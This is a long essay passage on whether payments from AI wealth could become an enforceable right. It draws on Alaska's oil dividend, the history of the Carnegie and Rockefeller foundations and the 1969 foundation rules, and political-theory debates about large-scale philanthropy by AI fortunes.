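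These results are reassuring for a dividend of $1,000 or $2,000. They are weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to replace a wage, and the extra local spending would create fewer jobs if machines did most of the work.

### What Alaskans can claim

The dividend formula is still law, but the state doesn't follow it. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, calculates that the formula would have paid each Alaskan roughly $3,900 in 2026, more than three times what they got. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, points out that cutting them works like a tax. The tax is regressive because it takes the same $2,700 from a fisherman as from a surgeon.

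Legislators can depart from the formula because of *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), a lawsuit over Governor Bill Walker's 2016 veto. The Alaska Supreme Court based its decision on a clause in the state constitution that forbids earmarking revenue. The delegates who wrote the constitution wanted the legislature to weigh all the state's needs each year. The 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the fund from this ban, but the court found that the exemption did not cover withdrawals. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

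There is a good case for this arrangement, since a legislature that has to pay for schools and snow plows should be able to decide that they matter more this year than a larger dividend. But it gives Alaskans weaker rights than the formula suggests. An eligible resident can appeal if the state wrongly denies her the $1,200 her neighbors received, but no court will order it to pay her $3,900. Marshall's *Citizenship and Social Class* describes social rights of this kind, where the state owes something to society as a whole and any failure to provide it has to be remedied in parliament instead of a court.

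Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped that people who received a yearly check would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. The fund has lasted, but Alaskans have been less successful at defending the dividend. Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed ending it with a single $10,000 payment, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. That would equal ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate, but less than three at the rate Keithley calculates. The winner of the election, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution's rules on the fund. According to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026), he helped lead a legislative group in 2021 that favored protecting the dividend in the constitution too.

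### Votes, unions and nations

Marshall thought people normally win social rights by using political power. British history fits this fairly well. Many working men gained the vote in 1867 and 1884, their unions helped found the Labour Party, and the 1908 pensions came two years after Labour's first real success in a general election. Unions also used strikes and collective bargaining to establish a claim to decent living standards, even before most workers had learned to use the vote.

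Events do not always happen in this order. In the 1880s, when Germany's constitution gave the elected parliament little control over the government, Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance and pensions, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. A powerful company might likewise support a dividend to keep the public quiet. But Bismarck was responding to a labor movement he feared, so his example still suggests that people without any power have to rely on the kindness of those who have it.

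*Citizenship Today* notes that Marshall later became less convinced of the strength of social rights. Feminist critics add that his sequence describes the history of men. Married women in England could not own property on equal terms until the 1880s. No woman could vote in a parliamentary election until 1918, a decade after women began to draw pensions.

In "Contract versus Charity" (1992), Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon argued more broadly that Americans tend to see every payment as either a contract, in which people get what they paid for, or charity, in which they get something for nothing. This leaves little room for what people owe one another as members of a society. Social Security looks like a contract, although many retired people have received more than they put in, and welfare for single mothers looks like charity even though raising children is work. Justice Black followed this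 pattern when he dissented in Nestor's case because he thought Nestor had paid for his pension, and again ten years later when he called welfare a gratuity.

An AI dividend would be vulnerable to the same way of thinking. People who have lost their jobs can't contribute to an insurance fund, so the payments they received would look like charity. Paine's proposal and Alaska's dividend avoid this problem by treating recipients as part owners collecting their share. Shared ownership is easier to argue for with oil under public land than with software built by a private company, unless the public has one of the earlier claims that philosophers dispute.

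### Which conditions would an AI dividend meet?

A company's voluntary dividend would probably meet only one of the five conditions that made relief a right. The company could pay everyone of a certain age without asking whether they were poor, but it could change that rule next month. The other four conditions are missing from any payment that a company has merely announced.

A federal dividend could meet all five, but Congress would have to write them into the law. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill for the 50% public stake that Senator Sanders wants, promises a dividend but does not guarantee one. The fund would give the Treasury 5% of its value each year for "direct payments" and other measures, such as health care and housing. The bill's sponsors estimate that the fund would start at $7 trillion, and 5% of that would pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year.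 But Congress could spend the whole 5% on hospitals instead. That might be a better use of the money, but the woman in Ohio would have no claim to a payment.

The money would also be less secure than Alaska's. The Permanent Fund long ago invested most of its oil money in a broad range of assets, and it holds roughly $144,000 per dividend recipient. The proposed AI fund would begin with about $20,000 per American, all of it in one industry. If AI shares lost half their value, the yearly payout would fall by half.

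Americans already have the vote, which British workers had to win before they could get much else. Alaska's experience suggests that voters can keep a dividend going for more than 40 years, though not at its full value. But if AI weakens people's leverage as workers and taxpayers, they would be better able to demand a legal right to a dividend before they depend on it than afterwards.

The closest parallel to the woman in Nairobi may be the newcomer whom an English parish sent away. Marshall wrote that the citizenship he described was "by definition, national". Britain could move responsibility for poor relief from the parish to the nation because Parliament could tax the whole country and residents could eventually vote for Parliament. No government can tax AI companies on behalf of the whole world, and the woman in Nairobi has no vote in the countries that can tax them.

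## What did the fights over Carnegie's and Rockefeller's fortunes settle?

While Britain was turning poor relief into a right, the richest Americans were setting up private foundations to give their money away. Critics of Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, and John D. Rockefeller, who made his in oil, said the money had never properly been theirs. Congress argued about these foundations, on and off, for almost 60 years before it passed the main rules they still follow.

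### Carnegie's case for rich trustees

In *The Gospel of Wealth* (1889), Carnegie argued that large factories made goods so cheaply that ordinary workers could buy what had once been luxuries. But competition also forced employers to hold wages down, and it greatly enriched the few people who could run a big business well. Carnegie admitted that this drove rich and poor apart. He still thought that nearly everyone lived better under this system, and that abolishing private property or competition would destroy those gains.

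Carnegie thought a rich man should give away the money he didn't need while he was alive. He believed that large inheritances usually harmed the children who received them, and that a bequest to charity deserved little gratitude because the donor would have taken the money with him if he could. After providing modestly for his family, the rich man should treat the rest as a trust fund and act as "the mere agent and trustee for his poorer brethren".

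Carnegie also argued that the trustee shouldn't simply pay higher wages. His example was the Cooper Institute, a free college in New York. He thought that if its founder had paid out the same money in wages, workers would have wasted much of it on "the indulgence of appetite", and even the part they spent on their homes would have done less good than a college that taught one generation after another.

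He may have been right about the college, but the comparison assumes that the employer was free to choose. If the workers were owed higher wages, it wouldn't matter that a college would do more good with the money. Carnegie's trustee is also odd because he appoints himself and answers only to public opinion. Normally somebody else appoints a trustee, and the beneficiaries can take him to court.

Carnegie did accept one claim that the public could enforce. He wanted the state to tax large estates steeply, taking perhaps half of a millionaire's estate, so that a man who hoarded his money could not deprive the community of "its proper share".

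### Homestead

Three years later, Carnegie's company broke the union at its steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. His partner Henry Clay Frick wanted to cut pay rates. When the union refused, Frick locked the workers out and sent for 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. At least ten people died on July 6, 1892, when the guards arrived by river and fought with the workers. The state militia then occupied the town, and Frick reopened the mill with non-union workers.

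Carnegie spent that summer in Scotland, and he later told a federal commission that he had played no part. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014) calls this a lie because Carnegie had told Frick to break the union while he was away. Carnegie's letters to Frick that spring, which promised support for a fight, support the blog's claim.

Some workers saw Carnegie's gifts as their own money coming back to them. Trade unionists in Pennsylvania protested when he gave the city of New Castle a library, which they said the "sweat and blood of thousands of workers" had built, according to History Matters' *The Gospel According to Andrew*. In the 1890s, 20 of the 46 Pennsylvania local governments he approached about libraries turned him down, as NonProfit PRO's *Philanthropy Should Be Controversial* reports. Some may have refused because of their budgets rather than Homestead, since Carnegie generally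 paid for a building only if the town provided the site and promised to fund the library from taxes. This condition at least let local officials decide whether they wanted the gift, whereas his steelworkers had no say in whether he spent money on libraries or on wages.

### Rockefeller asks Congress for a charter

By 1905 Rockefeller was growing richer faster than he could give money away. *Beyond Charity* (Abrahamson, 2013), a history published by the Rockefeller Foundation, describes how Rockefeller's adviser Frederick Gates urged him to create huge permanent charities. Congress had already chartered one Rockefeller charity, the General Education Board, in 1903. Rockefeller now wanted a charter for a foundation with a much wider purpose, "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world". Gates expected a fight over Rockefeller's right "to give away his own money as he deems fit",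 and thought Rockefeller would win.

A senator introduced the bill in March 1910, while the government was suing to break up Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, as an illegal monopoly. Attorney General George Wickersham called the foundation "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth", as quoted by NonProfit PRO. Other critics objected that it could last forever, that no public body would oversee it, and that its purpose allowed almost anything. Jacob Schurman, the president of Cornell University and a trustee of one of Carnegie's foundations, pointed out that the trustees could campaign for free trade or tariffs and pay to spread Christianity or Buddhism.

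Other critics cared more about how the money was made. *Rob Reich Responds* quotes former president Theodore Roosevelt, who said that no amount of charity could make up for "the misconduct in acquiring" such fortunes. The English writer G. K. Chesterton compared rich donors to medieval barons who gave land to the Church to make up for their robberies. He wrote that the monks had at least recorded a gift from "a bad baron", whereas their modern counterparts called the donor a good one.

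Rockefeller's advisers spent three years negotiating. By January 1913 they had agreed to these terms:

- The foundation could hold no more than $100 million.
- It had to spend its income and could not add it to the endowment.
- A group of public figures, including the President and the Chief Justice, could reject new trustees.
- The trustees could start spending the endowment itself after 50 years, and Congress could make them spend all of it after 100.
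- Congress could change or repeal the charter at any time.

Jerome Greene, another adviser, now described the money as a gift "to the people of the United States" that was "to be controlled by them". Gates, by contrast, had defended a man's right to do as he liked with his own money.

The House passed the bill by 152 votes to 65. A Senate committee recommended it too, but a small group of opponents kept it from a final vote before the session ended. Congress therefore never voted down Rockefeller's terms. But those terms dealt with control, so they could not satisfy anyone who agreed with Roosevelt, who objected to how Rockefeller had made the money.

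Rockefeller's lawyers then went to the New York legislature with a simpler charter without the concessions. The legislature approved it unanimously in April 1913, and the governor signed it in May. The charter sets no limit on the Rockefeller Foundation's property, though the legislature may later impose one, and it lets the trustees spend the money as they think best.

The missing limit soon mattered, because the Foundation quickly outgrew the size Rockefeller had offered Congress. He gave $100 million in the first year and another $82.8 million in 1919, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*. One of his lawyers had concluded years earlier that a state charter would serve almost as well as a federal one. Congress had little bargaining power over a donor who needed only one state's consent. New York's legislators ended up approving an institution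 meant to serve all mankind, much as Delaware's attorney general later bargained with OpenAI on humanity's behalf.

### Ludlow and the Walsh Commission

On April 20, 1914, National Guardsmen and mine guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners and their families at Ludlow, Colorado. About 20 people died, including two women and eleven children who suffocated in a pit under a burning tent. The Rockefellers were the largest shareholders in the main mining company. John D. Rockefeller Jr., president of the new foundation, sat on the company's board and had backed its refusal to recognize the union.

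Later that year the Rockefeller Foundation hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labor minister, to study relations between employers and workers. A federal commission already investigating labor conflict, chaired by the lawyer Frank Walsh, obtained the letter inviting King. It said that Rockefeller and Greene wanted his help in "their purely corporate capacity as owners and directors of large industries". This was damaging because a charity was paying for advice that its president wanted as a businessman. King later designed a scheme for the Colorado company that let miners elect representatives but kept their union out.

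The commissioners could not agree on their conclusions and produced three separate reports in 1915. Walsh and three labor members signed the most radical one. They calculated that the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations had at least $250 million between them, with an income at least twice federal spending on education and social services. They argued that these funds came from underpaying workers or overcharging customers, and so "by every right, belong to the American people".

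If Walsh and his allies were right, the foundations were giving away money they owed. But they did not work out how much of either fortune came from low wages or high prices. Kerosene became much cheaper while Standard Oil dominated the market, although more competition might have cut the price further. Even if they had proved a debt to steelworkers or oil customers, that money would not have been owed to the American people as a whole.

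Walsh's group wanted to abolish the big foundations but could not define them in a way that excluded ordinary charities. They proposed strict federal charters instead. Congress would limit a foundation's size and list its permitted activities, and the trustees would have to give Congress six months' notice before starting anything new. Inspectors would examine the accounts. Congress passed none of this.

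### Giving away the shares and keeping the company

In the 1930s, rich families also began using foundations to avoid estate tax while keeping control of their companies. The top federal rate had reached 70%, and Henry Ford feared that his heirs would have to sell the Ford Motor Company to pay the tax. *Control Stock* (Abrahamson, 2020) explains his lawyer's solution. Ford and his son left 95% of the company's shares, which carried no votes, to a new Ford Foundation, and the family kept the 5% that carried all the votes. Ford's heirs saved an estimated $321 million in tax and still ran the company. Until Ford died in 1947, the foundation gave away only about $1 million a year.

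Hundreds of business owners copied him. In 1960 *Business Week* wrote that the real motive behind most foundations was "keeping control of wealth (even while the wealth itself is given away)". Anthropic's founders have separated votes from wealth in a similar way, although nothing suggests they did so to avoid tax.

Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, began investigating foundations in 1961. He eventually produced more than 5,000 pages of reports, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. Patman argued that great fortunes were escaping tax and leaving ordinary families to make up the difference. He exposed real abuses, but some of his data was poor and he rarely showed how common the abuses were.

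The Treasury did a more careful study in 1965, using a survey of about 1,300 foundations. It found serious abuses at a minority of them and rejected Patman's claim that foundations had too much economic power. Its evidence on family companies was especially strong. The surveyed foundations had 213 holdings that amounted to at least a fifth of a business, and about half of these had paid the foundation nothing that year. Of the holdings that amounted to at least half of a business, more than 70% had paid nothing. According to *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000), a history by a lawyer who testified to Congress, the Treasury concluded that donors mostly kept these holdings for reasons other than charity.

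Foundations did badly in the congressional hearings of 1969. Fishman (2020), in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*, describes how Representative John Rooney complained that an election opponent had won over voters by announcing grants from his own foundation when he visited churches and synagogues. The Ford Foundation had to defend $131,000 in grants to eight former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy, who had been assassinated the year before. John D. Rockefeller III said he had owed no income tax since 1961 because of his charitable gifts but had chosen to pay 5% to 10% anyway, a choice most Americans did not have. The final bill passed 381 to 2 in the House and 71 to 6 in the Senate.

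### The 1969 rules and their effects

| What some donors or foundations had been doing | Rule in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 |
|---|---|
| Donors took a tax deduction at once, while their foundations gave little or nothing | Each year a foundation must pay out its investment income or 6% of its investment assets, whichever is more |
| Donors borrowed from their foundations or traded with them | A foundation may not make such deals with its main donors, its managers or their families, with few exceptions |
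| Families used foundations to keep control of a company | A foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock |
| Foundations paid for local voter drives or gave grants that looked like political favors | A foundation may not try to influence elections, and faces tight limits on lobbying, voter registration and grants to individuals |

The payout rule and the limit on holdings reinforce each other. Suppose a foundation's only asset was $1 billion of shares in a family business that paid no dividends. Before 1969, it could go years without giving anything away. Under the new rule it would have to pay out $60 million a year, so it would need to sell shares or get the company to pay dividends. The limit on holdings could force it to sell shares even if the company paid dividends, though Congress gave some older foundations up to 35 years to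 do so. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% would probably exceed the limit if the organization were legally a private foundation.

Before 1969, self-dealing was illegal only if the terms were unfair, which was hard to prove. The main penalty was losing the foundation's tax exemption, which officials rarely imposed. In 1969, Congress replaced the fairness test with a near-total ban and penalties that grew with the offense. It also taxed foundations' investment income at 4%, a rate it later reduced.

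The disaster that foundation leaders predicted did not come. Clotfelter (1985), in *Foundations*, cites a sample of 326 large foundations whose average payout rose from 4.2% of assets in 1968 to 6.6% in 1973. Some of the increase probably came from falling share prices, because the same grants are a larger percentage of a smaller endowment. Clotfelter concluded that the Act had raised payouts slightly. The rule mattered most to the largest foundations, which in 1979 gave only 11% more than the law required, while the smallest gave more than three times the minimum.

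The number of foundations created each year fell by more than half between 1969 and 1973. But the decline had started before the Act, and Abrahamson notes that the number rose again in the late 1980s and soared in the 1990s. Existing foundations' assets also grew by about 19% between 1962 and 1979, after inflation.

Congress has since relaxed the payout rule. It cut the minimum to 5% in 1976, and in 1981 it stopped requiring foundations to pay out all their income when that exceeded the minimum. Donors can also avoid the rules by choosing a different legal form. Reich points to the growing number of rich people who give through ordinary companies, which can keep their giving secret.

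### What Congress left to the trustees

The 1969 Act settled that private foundations could exist and could last forever. A Senate committee had wanted to end each foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected the proposal. Congress also required donors who receive a tax deduction to let the money reach charity reasonably soon, and barred them from using it for their own business.

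In 1969 Congress required foundations to spend a minimum amount each year, but it did not decide who should choose their aims. Patman had complained that one of the Mellon banking family's foundations was spending untaxed money on research into medieval tombstones in Bosnia instead of on the poor of Pittsburgh. The new rules still allowed a foundation to devote all its spending to such research.

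Congress also did not accept Walsh's claim that the money already belonged to the public. The Treasury made the more modest argument that the public gives up tax revenue when someone donates to a foundation, so it should get some charity in return. This argument holds even if the donor earned every dollar fairly. It gives the public a reason to insist that the money go to charity, but not necessarily a right to choose which charity.

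The limits Congress did place on foundation grants gave critics of political control a good example. The Ford Foundation had funded a civil rights group that registered Black voters in Cleveland before the city elected its first Black mayor, Carl Stokes, in 1967. Congress responded by allowing grants for voter registration only to nonpartisan groups that worked in at least five states. According to Fishman, many African Americans saw this as a racist backlash. Some of the southern politicians who voted on the rules had built their careers while their states kept most Black people from voting, so the rules had a weaker democratic mandate than the lopsided votes suggest.

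### Judging foundations by their results

Defenders of the great foundations can point to the campaign against hookworm, a parasite that infected about 40% of schoolchildren in the areas surveyed across the American South. Rockefeller gave $1 million for the campaign in 1909. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, it treated people and helped set up county health departments that later took on other diseases. The economist Hoyt Bleakley found in 2007 that school attendance and literacy had risen most in the places with the most hookworm, and that children who grew up after the campaign earned more as adults. David Roodman reexamined the question with more census data in 2018 and was less convinced, because those places seemed to have been catching up anyway.

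There is good evidence that Carnegie's libraries benefited their towns. The economists Enrico Berkes and Peter Nencka compared towns that built one with towns that won approval for a grant but turned it down. Over the next 20 years, the towns with libraries produced roughly a tenth more patents.

Farming may be the most impressive case. From 1906 the General Education Board paid for demonstrations of better farming methods in the South, which became the model for a national system of county advisers. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation began breeding better crops with the Mexican government, work that led to the high-yielding wheat of the Green Revolution. The economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimate that such crop varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010, though governments paid for much of the later work.

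Foundations have also used their freedom badly. For two decades, a research institution that Carnegie had endowed ran the Eugenics Record Office, which campaigned for laws to sterilize people it considered unfit.

In the successful cases, public authorities could generally refuse. Towns had to vote money for Carnegie's libraries, southern states had to cooperate with the hookworm campaign, and Mexico's government was a partner in the wheat program. The results therefore support letting foundations try things that governments might later adopt more than they support Carnegie's belief that a rich man knows what is best for people without consulting them.

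Rockefeller offered Congress a limit on his foundation's size, a public veto over its trustees and a date after which Congress could close it. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware include none of these, although they give state officials some oversight of safety and of who controls the company. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion holding is roughly 50 times the limit Rockefeller offered, adjusted for inflation.

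## Is giving on this scale an undemocratic use of power?

Rockefeller's critics worried about $100 million. By one estimate, AI fortunes could soon pay for $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. Some political theorists think gifts of this size give donors power that nobody should have in a democracy, even if the donors fully own the money and use it well.

### How much money there may be

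The estimate comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money:

| Source | Assumptions | Available for giving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 13% of a company worth $900 billion, of which they give away 80% | $90 billion |
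| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, raised because the company's value has grown | $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it each year, they will give $37 billion a year. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%, they will give $111 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds down to $100 billion. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to *AI safety philanthropic capital*, so the new money would add 6% to 16% to that.

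The spending rate is the weakest assumption. The OpenAI Foundation would have to give $22 billion a year, but in March it planned on at least $1 billion. If it gave only that much and everyone else gave 10%, the total would be $16 billion. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist (not Charles Reich, who wrote about welfare as property), raised further doubts in a July debate, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* He said that rich people's giving had stayed at around 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier booms. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion. But he also thought the estimate could be far too low, because donors who expect AI to end scarcity have a reason to spend before it does.

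His opponent, Alexander Berger, thought 10% was reasonable and noted that $40 billion a year was about what the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025. Berger runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which TNW describes as the largest expected beneficiary of the new money.

Ransohoff mainly worries that there won't be enough good organizations to fund. Two nonprofit leaders replied in Fortune (2026) that America already has 1.8 million nonprofits, and that technology donors wrongly assume these organizations lack talent and ambition. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, say these donors are entering a broken system. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) predicts that the money will change less than people expect.

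The question is partly whose judgment should count. If the staff of a food bank and an AI engineer with $50 million to give disagree about what a town needs, the engineer decides how the money is spent.

### Influence over public decisions

In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that rich people's influence can be undemocratic even when they mean well and never deal with a politician. People who worry about money in politics usually have in mind selfish donors who buy access to politicians. Saunders-Hastings thinks democracy requires citizens to relate to one another as equals and to share control over matters that affect everyone, such as how schools teach children. A large gift can give that control to someone whom nobody elected and nobody can remove.

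In a 2022 interview with the Prindle Institute, Emma Saunders-Hastings gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered to help states apply for federal education money if they could show that they shared its priorities. She compares this to a campaign donation with conditions attached, although nobody involved was corrupt in the ordinary sense.

The offer was part of a campaign for the Common Core, standards for what children should learn in math and English. In 2008 two of its advocates asked Bill Gates to fund it. His foundation spent more than $200 million, according to a 2014 investigation by Lyndsey Layton of The Washington Post. It paid the groups that developed the standards and others that promoted them, including both national teachers' unions and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In 2009 the federal government announced a $4.35 billion competition that favored states with shared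 standards. The Gates Foundation offered selected states up to $250,000 each for consultants to help them apply. After other states complained, it extended the offer to those that met its criteria, which included having signed up to the Common Core effort. Within a few years, 45 states had adopted the standards.

The results were disappointing. One federally funded study found small declines in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade math, while a 2021 study by Joshua Bleiberg found a small gain in math. Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina dropped the standards in 2014.

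State officials adopted the Common Core, legislatures could repeal it, and the federal prize was more than 20 times what the Gates Foundation spent, so it would be an exaggeration to say that Gates imposed it. But many of the organizations best placed to argue publicly about the standards had taken money from his foundation.

The education historian Diane Ravitch, who complained about the big foundations' push for school reform, recalls in *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (2013) that foundations used to try out many different ideas. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich wonders whether Ravitch would have celebrated if the foundations had promoted reforms she liked. That is a fair question for any critic, and Saunders-Hastings has a good answer because she objects to the donor's control whatever the donor wants.

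Berger disagrees with both of them. He thinks a billionaire's giving is much like anyone else's, an attempt to improve the world according to the giver's own values, and that a free society shouldn't demand a public justification for it. Reich replied with a story about Gates, who watched a documentary while on a treadmill, liked the curriculum it described, and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said that he also has ideas about education while exercising, but nobody has to listen to them. Berger's view works well for a new museum, which people can ignore, but less well for a curriculum that children have to study.

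### Nobody to answer to

A company that makes bad products loses customers, and a politician who makes bad decisions may lose an election, but a foundation can run a bad program for ten years without facing either consequence. In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich therefore argues that large foundations are an oddity in a democracy and deserve scrutiny instead of automatic gratitude.

Yet Reich defends foundations for two reasons. The first is pluralism, since donors can support causes and opinions that the majority doesn't care for. The second is discovery, since a foundation can spend 20 years on an idea that may fail, while politicians want results before the next election and companies want a return. If the idea works, Reich thinks the foundation should ask the public to adopt it, usually through a legislature. He describes this as an audition, with the donor as a humble petitioner.

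Other defenders think foundations are already accountable. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* compares them to federal judges, who don't face elections but still respond to informal pressure. The comparison is weak, since judges have to publish reasons and higher courts can overrule them. Reich adds that a foundation worried about its reputation will avoid risky projects, the kind he most wants it to fund.

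Reich's defense therefore depends on foundations being free to fail, so he can't easily demand much more accountability while they experiment. He relies on the public to check them once the experiment is over. This worked fairly well when the Gates Foundation paid about $212 million towards a $575 million trial of new ways to evaluate and reward teachers. RAND, a research organization, reported in 2018 that students had not done better, and other districts could learn from the failure. Most states skipped this stage with the Common Core, adopting it before anyone had tested it in classrooms.

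Saunders-Hastings asks why only rich people should get to experiment. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* sets out her alternative, in which the government would reduce tax breaks for foundations and use the money for grants of $10 million or $50 million. Anyone could propose a project, and a jury or a lottery would choose the winners. Reich answers that public bodies such as the National Science Foundation already fund experiments, and that politicians interfere with them. The Senate had recently voted to end nearly all of the agency's grants for political science. A lottery would make it harder to punish a particular project, but Congress could still cancel the lottery.

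### The taxpayer's share

The public also helps pay for private giving. Suppose a founder gives a charity $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing. Under federal rules for 2026, the deduction can save the founder up to $350,000 in income tax. The founder also avoids about $238,000 of tax on the profit from selling the shares. The Treasury gives up as much as $588,000, or about 59 cents per dollar donated, for a cause the founder chose. A nurse who takes the standard deduction, pays tax at 22% and gives $1,000 in cash saves $220, or 22 cents per dollar.

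Reich would replace the deduction with a capped tax credit, so that the state would support each citizen's choices more equally. He also criticizes donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take the tax break now and choose the recipients later, with no deadline. Berger thinks the tax treatment of shares is a bigger problem, because these funds seem to pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich points out that some accounts can still pay nothing for decades.

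This objection applies less neatly to AI wealth than to ordinary fortunes. Donors can generally deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of their income, so a founder who gives away 80% of a fortune at once may never deduct most of the gift. The OpenAI Foundation got its shares in a restructuring, so no donor claimed a deduction for them. But the Foundation would owe no federal tax if it sold $10 billion of shares with no original cost, while an ordinary company would owe $2.1 billion.

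According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many libertarians also oppose the subsidy because it forces taxpayers to support other people's causes. Abolishing the subsidy would fully answer this objection but would do little to reduce donors' influence. A founder who offered states $1 billion to change their schools would have just as much power over those states if the money were fully taxed.

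### Does the donor know best?

Saunders-Hastings also objects to how donors treat the people they help. Boesch (2024), in *Private virtues, public vices*, quotes her definition of paternalism: trying to influence someone's choices in a way that expresses the judgment that the donor is better at making them. Her example is a scholarship for students who agree not to drink, to keep a curfew and to have no guests in their rooms.

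Students can turn the scholarship down, so one could reply that it only gives them another option. Many philosophers have thought that paternalism requires coercion. But Saunders-Hastings thinks the insult remains even if the student is free to refuse, and that a long relationship with such a donor can teach people to defer.

Suppose an AI founder gives the woman in Ohio $1,000 that she can spend only on retraining, because he thinks she would waste cash. Carnegie had the same worry about paying his workers more. The condition would be insulting even if an irrevocable trust guaranteed her the money and nobody could threaten to take it away, so paternalism is a different complaint from domination.

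Giving goods instead of cash isn't always paternalistic. A donor who sends vaccines to a country where nobody can buy them provides something cash would not. A founder who chooses to fund malaria research over opera isn't insulting anyone either.

Boesch gives the harder case of a donor who funds places at a college with an excellent liberal arts curriculum, believing that students can't appreciate such an education until they have had one. That may be an honest opinion about what is valuable, and a donor with no such opinions would have little reason to give. Saunders-Hastings can accept this, since she claims only that donors should avoid paternalism where they can. Her objection is strongest when the recipient knows more than the donor, as the woman in Ohio probably does about whether she needs a course or a car repair.

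### What should donors leave alone?

In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), the political theorist Theodore Lechterman argues that citizens should decide matters of basic justice together. He concludes that donors should leave essential public goods, such as a decent minimum of schooling and health care, to public institutions, even if donors would provide them well. Donors may still pay for discretionary goods, which justice doesn't require. This is nearly the opposite of Cordelli's view that donors should start with what the poor are owed.

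Lechterman doesn't want rich people to dominate discretionary giving either, since gifts to advocacy groups affect what the public hears and discusses. He would give every citizen equal vouchers to donate to such groups. A rich person could buy more, but each extra voucher would cost more than the last.

Suppose a foundation wants to pay laid-off workers a minimum income. Lechterman would say this is the state's job. If the state won't do it, the foundation may step in for a while, but it should give the workers some say in the program and some oversight of it. Reich would welcome a trial, provided a legislature then decided whether to continue it. Saunders-Hastings would ask who sets the terms and whether the workers object to them.

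Saunders-Hastings doubts that Lechterman's line between essentials and extras is clear enough to use. Schools provide both, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about which is which. New textbooks, for example, might be either. Lechterman concedes that his theory needs a fuller account of the minimum, and would judge each service separately. He objects that Saunders-Hastings never explains which matters are of common concern. She replies that nobody can settle this in advance. For example, the name over a gallery door used to seem like a private matter, until people learned what the Sackler family's company had done to spread opioid addiction.

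Lechterman's rule is more useful to a donor deciding what to fund now, but it assumes that the state fulfils its own responsibilities. Saunders-Hastings's approach suits a country with unresponsive institutions, though a donor using it may learn only afterwards that a gift was a mistake.

### People who can't vote

Berger's best argument is that private donors can help people whom even a perfect democracy would neglect, because donors don't have to please the electorate. Children who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, and their parents can't pay enough to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote there yet, and future generations can't vote at all.

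Reich admits that his theory was designed for a single democratic country and doesn't transfer easily to global giving. The woman in Nairobi can't vote on what the OpenAI Foundation does, but she can't vote for the US Congress either, and the Foundation is at least free to help her. Saunders-Hastings warns that foreign donors can weaken democracy in the countries they help, because health officials may start answering to the donors instead of to voters. That risk is a good reason for donors to work with local governments, but a weak reason to withhold a vaccine.

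The argument is weaker for the distant future. Malaria patients can say that a clinic isn't working, but people born in 300 years can't correct a donor who misjudges what they will need. Reich thinks much of the planning on their behalf is guesswork.

A related defense is that giving adds options without taking any away. That is true of a free clinic that people may use or ignore, as long as the government doesn't respond by closing its own. But when a public body accepts a grant with conditions, its officials make a choice that binds everyone.

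Some defenders would say that results matter more than procedure. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives, and it would be cruel to make the patients wait for a vote. Saunders-Hastings doesn't argue that they should wait, only that such benefits aren't produced democratically. She also accepts that undemocratic giving can be a useful counterweight to worse influences. This seems right, but a donor who justifies giving by its results has to achieve them, and the malaria programs have much better evidence behind them than the Common Core had in 2010.

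### One very large donor

Reich's two defenses work best when there are many foundations and none is dominant. Pablo Eisenberg and Stanley Katz, who also wrote about foundations for Boston Review, proposed capping each foundation's assets at $5 billion or $15 billion. Reich didn't think this was urgent. He noted that American public schools spent more than $600 billion a year, which made the Gates Foundation's $3 billion in grants look "puny".

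Comparing the size of foundation spending with public spending can mislead. The Gates Foundation spent $200 million on the Common Core school standards over several years, which was about 0.03% of one year's US school spending. But most of a school budget goes to salaries and buildings that officials can't easily change, so a small amount of flexible money can have a large effect on policy.

Ransohoff values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $220 billion, about 15 times the higher of the two proposed caps. If the Foundation spent $22 billion a year, as her estimate assumes, it would spend nearly half as much as the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research.

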